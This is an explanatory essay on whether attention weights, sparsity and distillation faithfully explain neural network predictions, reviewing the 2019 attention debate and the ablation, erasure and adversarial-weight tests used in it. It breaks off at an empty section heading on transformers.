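# Whether attention, sparsity and distillation explain deep models faithfully

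## What faithfulness means and what each method simplifies

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a paragraph of text, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the millions or billions of connection weights used in this arithmetic, but doesn't reveal what each weight does. Interpretability research tries to explain the network in a form people can read. One method is to display the network's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to an average inside the network. Another is to make the network, or a description of it, sparse, so that most of its numbers are zero. A third is to distil the network, which means training a simpler model to imitate its outputs. Each method leaves out most of the computation, and the resulting account may or may not describe how the network reached its output.

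*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows a film review of about fifty words as a heatmap, shading each word by its attention weight in a sentiment classifier. The classifier outputs 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The heatmap highlights "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time".

That highlight could mean that deleting "waste" would raise the score, or that "waste" would keep the score low with every other word gone. It could also be a claim about the weights themselves, in which case moving them to other words should change the score, as Jain and Wallace tested with this review. These claims can differ in truth. The reviewer also writes about wanting to leave the theater, and a classifier that had picked up the complaint from there might give the same score without "waste", even if "waste" alone would have been enough. The shading doesn't show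 which of these claims, if any, is true, and neither does the reader's feeling that they would have picked "waste" too.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

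It is easy to produce a plausible explanation without ensuring that it is faithful. A network trained on explanations that people wrote will give fluent reasons for another network's verdicts, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the other network's computation. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. Suppose that in a classifier's training data the bad reviews mostly contained "movie" and the good ones "film". A faithful heatmap would then shade "movie", and most people would take the shading for a bug. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which one network puts another's activations (the values its units take on a given input) into words and a third network rebuilds the activations from those words. The text could contain everything needed to rebuild the activations and still be a code that no person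 can read.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate property, utility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heatmaps that highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These heatmaps would help people make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad predictions, yet every heatmap would be false. So neither user performance nor agreement with words that human annotators marked can establish faithfulness. People cannot judge it by eye either, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

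Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation shorter than the computation loses information and so will always differ from it on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

### What the three methods compute, and what they drop

A network with attention first turns each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$. It then computes a relevance score $s_t$ for each word. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights $\alpha_t$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the hidden states:

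$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The last layer of the classifier above computes its prediction from $h_\alpha$ alone. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts how people came to treat words with larger weights as more important. The transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and language models now use, repeats the attention operation many times in every layer. There the score is the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, and the weights are used to average other vectors, called values.

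An attention heatmap shows the weights $\alpha_t$ but not the hidden states $h_t$ they multiply. The hidden state at "waste" usually contains information from the surrounding words too, so a weight on that position is not quite a weight on that word. The heatmap also omits whatever the network does with the weighted average afterwards.

Sparsity enters through the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) has the standard form, for a network $h$ with parameters $\xi$ and $N$ training examples:

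$$\mathcal{L}(\xi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(h(x_i;\xi),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert \xi \rVert_0$$

The first term measures error. The second, the L0 penalty, counts the parameters that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the designer will accept for one parameter fewer. The L1 penalty replaces the count with the sum of absolute values, $\sum_j |\xi_j|$. For two parameters, 5 and 0.1, the L0 penalty is 2, and halving the larger parameter leaves it unchanged. The L1 penalty is 5.1, and halving the larger parameter lowers it by 2.5, so L1 pushes training to shrink even the parameters the model needs. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) identifies this shrinkage as the difference between the two penalties. However, the L0 count jumps instead of changing smoothly, so ordinary gradient training cannot minimize it, and a search through every pattern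 of zeros would have to cover $2^n$ patterns for $n$ parameters. In practice, researchers use L1 or a smooth approximation of L0.

Such a penalty produces weight sparsity when applied to connection weights, meaning that most connections are exactly zero. When applied to activations, it produces activation sparsity, meaning that only a few units or features are active on any one input. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that uses activation sparsity. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features, which people then try to name. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. In both cases, the named features do not account for the difference between the original values and the approximation.

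Distillation involves two models, a teacher and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. The recipe most people follow comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class, and a softmax with temperature $T$ turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

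Suppose the teacher sees a photograph of a BMW and computes logits of 5 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At $T=1$ the probabilities are roughly 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At $T=5$ they are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, and the information that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot becomes large enough for a student to learn from. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $y$ for the true label and $H$ for cross-entropy (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions), the student minimises

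$$\mathcal{L} = w\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-w)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the first term, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on matching the teacher. They wanted models that needed less computation to run, and they describe a network's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. The loss depends only on this mapping, so it does not reward the student for computing an output the way the teacher does.

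### Reading a model and replacing it

Each method has two uses, and arguments about faithfulness go wrong when people slide from one to the other.

| Method | Reading an existing model | Replacing it with a more readable one |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Highlight the words with large weights in a trained classifier | Train a classifier that sees only the words a first stage selects |
| Sparsity | Fit a sparse autoencoder or transcoder to a trained network | Train a network with most weights at zero, and use that |
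| Distillation | Fit a decision tree to a network's outputs, to explain the network | Put the decision tree to work and retire the network |

An explanation of an existing model has to match that model's own computation. A decision tree used as an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. The usual evidence for a surrogate is fidelity, meaning how often or how closely its outputs match the original's. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is hard to believe as a general claim. One program can multiply by repeated addition while another looks up the answer in a table. They agree on every entry in the table, but an account of how the first works is false of the second, and they stop agreeing on inputs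 outside the table. High fidelity shows only that a surrogate predicts the original on the kinds of inputs tested, though low fidelity does count against it.

When the aim is to replace the model, the explanation has to match the new model, not the old one, and the new model has to be accurate enough for the job. This standard is easier to meet, but a readable model does not meet it automatically. Jacovi and Goldberg want "inherently interpretable" models to pass the same tests as any other. For example, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of text snippets, regard models with the select-then-classify design in the table as faithful by construction, because we know which words the second stage received. But knowing those words does not explain why the first stage picked them or how the second stage used them.

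### The basic tests

A test of faithfulness has to be able to refute the explanation. One such test is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. If a heatmap looks the same afterward, it can't contain much information about the model.

The simplest test of a highlighted word is leave-one-out, which deletes the word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. This assumes that words contribute independently, but often they don't. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", either word may be enough for the model to judge the review negative. Deleting only one would then change nothing, so the test would rate both as unimportant.

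Testing the highlighted words as a group avoids part of this problem. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for a set of highlighted words $r$ in an input $x$, where $m(\cdot)_j$ is the model's confidence in the class $j$ that it originally predicted:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much a model's confidence in its prediction drops when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only those words are kept, so a lower sufficiency score is better. If a model's confidence that a review is negative is 0.99 with the full text, 0.60 without the highlighted words and 0.95 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.39 and sufficiency is 0.04. A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the words that supposedly explain the prediction made the model more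 confident in it.

Raw scores should be compared with a baseline. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72. But an empty input gets 0.50, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent, of what the text contributed. They then check whether random selections of the same size do as well, and caution that the result can depend on whether one deletes or replaces the other words.

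Researchers apply the same logic inside the network through ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. Here it is mainly used to test circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual criteria. A circuit is necessary if removing it harms performance on the task, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone, which researchers check by ablating everything else. Removing any part of a network tends to do some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the damage from ablating a circuit with that from ablating a random set of equal size.

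"Switching off" a part can mean several things. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since zero is far outside the usual range of a unit that normally stays between 3.9 and 4.1. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the last two methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Resampling from the same sentence with other names removes the part's information about the names but keeps its information about the grammar. Passing this test therefore shows that a circuit explains the choice of name,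 but not that it explains the grammar.

According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of inserting many real ones. If a unit takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, mean ablation inserts 0, a value the unit never has.

### Inputs and states the model never met

That unit illustrates a general weakness of removal tests. Deleting words leaves broken text, and ablating a unit can leave the network in a state that no real input produces. Such cases are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from those used for training or fitting. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when accuracy falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost information or the fact that what remains is out of distribution.

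Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Each word's importance is measured by replacing it with the placeholder for a hidden word, so every score depends on the model's output for that placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in the training data, that output reflects the model's random starting weights and various design choices, and little of what the model learned. Retraining the model on inputs with words removed makes such inputs familiar, but the test then describes the retrained model rather than the original. Hase and colleagues prefer to include inputs with random deletions in training from the start, but only someone who trains the model can do this.

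Even real activations can combine into a state that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them are at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from the centre. Keeping the first coordinate of one and inserting the second coordinate of the other gives the state $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The deviation $v$ is harmless if the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, because the layer's result is then unchanged. But the unnatural state can also activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and that pathway may even produce the answer the experimenter was hoping for.

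Another kind of test changes the text instead of removing much of it, which keeps the input closer to natural text. The researcher inserts or replaces a word so that the model's answer changes, then checks whether the explanation changes to match. If adding "not" turns a positive verdict negative, a faithful explanation of the new verdict should mention "not". Sun describes this test for explanations written in ordinary language, but it also suits heatmaps, and the equivalent for a surrogate is to check whether its answer flips when the original model's does. The test is better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Sun reports the objection that it measures only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, since both can change together without coming from the same internal computation.

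## Tests that replace or erase attention weights

In 2019 three pairs of researchers published experiments on whether attention weights explain the outputs of language-processing models, mostly text classifiers. The models were mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary, called the hidden state. The most common one in this dispute, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so its hidden state at any word can contain information from the whole text. Transformers have since taken over from recurrent networks, but much of the later argument about attention goes back to these tests.

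Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights are faithful, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on classifiers of reviews, news and medical records, and on models that answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Agreement with gradients and deletions

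For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with one based on leave-one-out scores and another based on gradients. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, here with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. A τ of 0.40 means agreement on about 70 percent of pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means agreement on about 54 percent.

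| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
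| CNN (questions about news stories) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

These are mean values, with a range where the two classes differ. The averaging encoder has no recurrent part, so each of its hidden states depends on one word alone. A little calculus shows why this matters. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the output layer and $\sigma'$ for the slope of its final function. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient for the word $x_t$ is

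$$g_t = \Big|\,\sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\Big|$$

In the averaging encoder, only $h_t$ depends on $x_t$, so the sum reduces to a single term with $\alpha_t$ as a factor. Attention and gradients are then almost certain to correlate, so the high figures in the table are partly a result of the encoder's structure. In a BiLSTM, every hidden state can depend on $x_t$, so the sum also includes the weights at all the other positions, and a word with almost no attention can still affect the output through its neighbours' hidden states. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) give an example where the vector at "movie" comes 80 percent from "movie" and 20 percent from "the" and "good", so a large weight on that vector would partly be a weight on "good".

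Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ has a weakness on long texts, which contain many irrelevant words in a more or less arbitrary order that τ counts as much as the order of the important ones. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on every task except sentence inference those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention may still pick out the right top few words, which are the ones people look at in a heatmap, and misorder only the rest. The experiment didn't settle this.

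A later, more basic objection, as Chaszczewicz puts it, is that using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is already nearly ideal. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), discusses a reply by Neely and colleagues that compared attention with five other ways of scoring words and found only slight agreement among the methods in general. Jain and Wallace had not called gradients the truth, and they admitted that how much correlation to demand is subjective. A τ of 0.08 shows that attention and gradients rank words differently, so a BiLSTM's attention heatmap shouldn't be read as a gradient map, but it can't show which ranking is wrong.

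### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

The second expectation can be tested without another method for comparison. Jain and Wallace took a trained model and a text, kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had held a very large share of the attention.

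Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. The output layer receives only the weighted average of the hidden states, so the raw score is $\sum_t \alpha_t c_t$, where $c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the contribution of position $t$ before weighting. Suppose two hidden states contribute 1.0 and 0.9, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Exchanging the weights gives 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, a drop of only 0.08. If the contributions were 1.0 and −1.0, the same exchange would change the score from 0.8 to −0.8. In general, exchanging two weights changes the score by $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(c_2-c_1)$, which is small whenever the contributions are similar, even if the weights are very different.

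In BiLSTMs the hidden states do tend to be alike. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this with what they call conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\Big(h_i,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\Big)$$

This measure is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way. Across the researchers' datasets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while randomly oriented vectors scored far lower, down to 0.02 on the longest texts. Recurrent classifiers also attended heavily to punctuation, which made up 11.0 percent of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6 percent of the attention. The researchers suggest that a hidden state may summarise the whole context instead of its own word. If so, a heatmap that shades a full stop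 may look absurd, but it correctly marks a position whose hidden state the model used.

Conicity can't be the whole explanation, however. A cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, which is not a narrow cone. Mohankumar and colleagues also measured a higher conicity on the Diabetes records (0.61) than on Yelp. Yet Jain and Wallace found that shuffling changed the output substantially on Diabetes, at least for patients whom the model judged diabetic. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in those records are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction collapses when those words lose their weight. This fits the arithmetic above, because hidden states can be similar overall and still differ sharply in the one direction that the output layer uses.

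Shuffling is a blunt tool, so Jain and Wallace also searched for what they call adversarial attention. For each text they looked for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original $\alpha$ that left the output almost unchanged. In its simplest form, with a single alternative per text, the search is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

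The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences in the output probabilities, which for a two-class model is the change in the probability of one class. The search allowed the output to change by at most $\epsilon$, set to 0.01 for classifiers and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, it found attention weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the film review, attention moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. In a toy story, John travelled to the garden, Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question was where Sandra is. The search moved the attention from Sandra's "garden" to John's, and the output changed by 0.003.

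For a classifier with two classes, the search would very likely have succeeded even if the hidden states had been quite different from one another. If three positions contribute 1, 0.5 and 0, weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a score of 0.5, yet the two heatmaps have no word in common. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens. Its weights only have to add up to 1 and reproduce one score, and these two equations leave 177 directions in which the weights can vary. The score can also change without affecting the output much. If a classifier gives a review 0.998, its raw score is about 6.2, and that score can fall to about 4.4 before the output changes by 0.01.

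### Erasing weights until the verdict changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, required only that attention identify the important hidden states, whatever those contain, rather than the important words. Their main models were hierarchical, with one attention layer to combine the words of each sentence and a second to combine the sentences. They also built flat versions with a single attention layer over all the words. In every model, they tested only the last attention layer.

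The tests erased a position by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the first leaves 0.75 and 0.25. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, giving the output layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. The tasks had five or ten classes, and a decision flip occurs when the class with the highest probability changes. A fall in that class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is not a flip, because it is still the highest.

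The first test compared erasing the sentence with the largest weight to erasing another sentence picked at random. On Yahoo questions, erasing the top sentence flipped about 9 percent of decisions, while erasing the random one flipped about 2 percent. The figures were about 14 and 4 percent on IMDB reviews, 10 and 5 percent on Amazon reviews, and 10 and 3 percent on Yelp reviews. Large weights therefore tend to mark more influential sentences. But erasing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 85 percent of cases, although the typical text had only between four and sixteen sentences. Even when the weights of two sentences differed by 0.4, erasing either one often changed the full set of output probabilities by almost the same amount.

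As with leave-one-out, a decision that stays the same after one weight is erased isn't strong evidence against attention. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sports may signal its topic in several sentences. They therefore erased whole sets of weights, starting with the largest and working down until the decision flipped. If another order flips the decision sooner, ordering by attention weight does not put the decisive positions first. They tried a random order, an order by the gradient of the model's top probability with respect to each attention weight, and an order by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

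The attention order usually gave a smaller decisive set than the random order, but often a larger one than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a recurrent or convolutional stage that mixes context into each position), the gradient order gave a smaller set than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient order gave the smaller set outnumbered those for which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

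Part of this advantage arises because attention weights have no sign. A sentence can receive a large weight but count against the final verdict, in which case erasing it would make the model more certain. The gradient order puts the sentences that support the verdict first, so it is better suited to a test that counts flips in the verdict. Serrano and Smith recognise that one could define importance more loosely, as influence towards any class, and that attention might do better by that definition. Their result does rule out reading the top of the attention ranking as a short list of the reasons for a decision.

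They also varied how far the encoder spreads information. In flat models with a recurrent encoder, they often had to erase a very large share of the words before the model's decision flipped. The decision flipped much sooner when the encoder used only two neighbours on either side of each word. It flipped sooner still with no encoder, and attention then ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for their averaging encoder, using a different test on different models. I think the firmest result of the whole dispute is that attention weights reflect the importance of words well to the extent that each hidden state still represents its own word.

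### The reply: train the alternative, then compare

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation experiments but criticized the search for alternative weights. They first objected that attention weights cannot be swapped in isolation, because a trained component computes them from the hidden states and the rest of the network learned alongside that component. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of that component, and separately for each text. They had shown that alternative weights exist, but had not shown a model that would produce them.

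The complaint that no trained model computes the substituted weights is strong when they are offered as a rival explanation of the model's behaviour. It is weaker when the swap only tests whether the output depends on where the weight falls, since any such test has to change the weights. The change is also fairly gentle, because the new average is still a mixture of hidden states from the same text. Bibal and colleagues report a more radical objection by Grimsley and colleagues, who hold that nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the network, and that attention weights alone therefore can't be a causal explanation. This seems too strong for a classifier with one attention layer. Jain and Wallace did hold everything else fixed, and the difficulty is interpreting the result.

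Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran only on the two-class tasks. The simplest checks whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared the F1 scores, which measure accuracy on the positive class, with 1 being perfect. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." This somewhat weakens the evidence in the table above, where 20 Newsgroups had by far the lowest correlations, but it doesn't account for the low τ on IMDB and Diabetes, where attention did improve the score.

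Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe can end with different attention weights. To get a baseline for this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the base model with eight random seeds and measured how far the weights diverged. On SST the weights were quite stable. On Diabetes, the weights for texts that the model judged negative were already rather arbitrary from one seed to the next, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for those texts were less impressive than they had looked. But if a different seed can change the heatmap and leave the predictions much the same, it is a mistake to read the heatmap as a fact about diabetes rather than about that particular training run.

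The main experiment replaced the search with training. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model $a$ to copy the base model's outputs with attention weights as different as possible from those of the base model $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the training rewards a difference in attention. Unlike the earlier search, which worked text by text, the training has to find one set of parameters that works for every text, which is harder. An example from IMDB shows the effect. For the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the earlier search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

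But the adversary did succeed in changing the attention weights with little effect on the output. On IMDB, one setting reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, while the output changed by 0.022 on average and the F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the base model. On SST, the divergence could rise with almost no change in output. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where the F1 score matched the base model's 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier picture a considerable exaggeration, but concede that their own curves lend support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

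### A word-by-word model as a diagnostic

Their last test checks whether the original weights are better than the alternatives in some way that doesn't show up in the predictions. They replaced the BiLSTM with a small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that processes each word separately from its neighbours. The MLP had to average its results using weights from another source. If those weights are higher for informative words, the MLP should do well. The table gives F1 scores, with the BiLSTM's scores at the top for comparison.

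| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

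Scores vary most in the Diabetes column. Discharge summaries in that dataset average 1,858 tokens, so with uniform weights an informative word gets only about 1/2,000 of the total weight, and the MLP scores 0.404. The score rises to 0.699 with weights the MLP learns itself and to 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights. The SST scores span only 0.012, but the order is the same in every column, so the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary.

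The adversary's weights did much worse than the base model's on three of the four tasks, and worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDB. Anemia was the exception, probably because the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the base model's on that task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that one can't treat the adversarial weights as an equally good explanation.

I think this conclusion should distinguish between words and positions. The adversary classified IMDB reviews as well as the base model did, so its weights worked with its own BiLSTM. They failed only when combined with an MLP that processes each word separately, probably because the adversary's BiLSTM had moved useful information to odd positions, where its attention could use it but the MLP could not. In that case, the weights would be a poor guide to the words but still an accurate record of the positions the adversary used. The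 diagnostic therefore measures whether weights point to words that are informative for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe what it detects as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model, whereas faithfulness concerns a particular model.

A second reason for caution is that the attention weights given to the MLP came from a BiLSTM, which had access to context that the MLP lacks. If the BiLSTM has in effect classified a mixed review as positive and then puts its weight on the one positive word, the weights convey that classification to the MLP as well as picking out the word. This could account for some of the improvement from 0.699 to 0.753, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

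### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The experiments reflected a disagreement about what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the film review's score. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first false.

For some claims they are plainly right. In the earlier example, either "waste" or "awful" is enough for a negative verdict, so "this word was enough" is true of both, and two different heatmaps can each be correct. Jain and Wallace thought the model should highlight all the sufficient words in such a case, though they granted that others may accept just one. But a claim about what the network relied on in a particular run has one right answer, even if that answer is "both words, about equally". In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*,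 a joint talk by one author from each side, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recount Jain's reply at the time: several valid causes can exist, but can we tell from attention which one the model used? The 2019 experiments did not provide a way to answer that question.

I think Jain's other reply was better. He agreed that the meaningful unit is the whole attention component, not one set of weights, but asked why papers then print heatmaps for a handful of examples. If a set of weights means something only together with the hidden states and the component that computed it, a heatmap of the weights alone leaves out what readers need to interpret it.

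The example of "was" also seems to me a weaker rival than it first appears. The word "was" doesn't make a review negative. The score stays about the same because the hidden state at "was" already contains enough of the surrounding complaint. The adversarial heatmap therefore shows that a weight on a position need not be a weight on the word printed there, but it doesn't give a competing account of which word mattered. This undermines the original heatmap, which was appealing because it seemed to point at words.

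Wiegreffe and Pinter think the need for uniqueness depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, they accept rival explanations and leave people to judge the result. If it has to make the link between inputs and outputs understandable, they consider uniqueness a well-defined requirement, and a model fails it if it can produce the same prediction from very different attention weights. Their trained adversary was meant to apply this requirement fairly. But the adversary has different parameters from the base model, so each heatmap may be faithful to its own model. The adversary counts as evidence against the original heatmap only if equal predictions mean equal reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption.

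Jain and Wallace established that a large weight on a word in a BiLSTM classifier doesn't show that the prediction depended on that word, or even on where the weight fell. Their title claims more than that, and their own averaging encoder and the Diabetes records are exceptions to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that trained weights carry information about which words are useful, and that some of Jain and Wallace's most striking results came from tasks that didn't need attention or from a search with too much freedom. They did not show that the heatmap of an individual text is faithful, and they say their results should give pause to anyone looking for the one true interpretation.

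Later work on the same kinds of model mostly specified more narrowly when attention weights can serve as explanations. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information hidden states carry about the model's output. They grouped the states with the largest weight in each text, then those with the second largest, and so on. For a BiLSTM with additive attention (which computes relevance scores with a small network instead of a dot product), the groups with more attention tended to carry more information, even after adversarial training. Where weights were nearly equal, their order meant little. These results are evidence that states with more attention tend to be more informative across a dataset. They are weaker evidence that a single heatmap is faithful, because the estimate pools thousands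 of texts and a state can contain information that the output layer ignores.

The task also matters. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found that when a model reads a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention works much like a gate and its weights don't explain the model's reasoning. When the task involves a second text, as in translation or inference, altering the learned weights significantly reduces performance, and attention looks more like an explanation. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's observation that random shuffling worked least well on questions about CNN stories, where the model chooses among many possible answers instead of two.

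By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that no single answer covers all models and datasets. They also doubted that heatmaps for individual inputs were still very useful. The 2019 classifiers computed one set of weights per text, whereas a language model with 40 layers and 40 attention heads per layer computes about 160,000 sets for a text of 100 tokens. The output of each layer also becomes the input to the next.

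## Why a large attention weight can have little influence in a transformer

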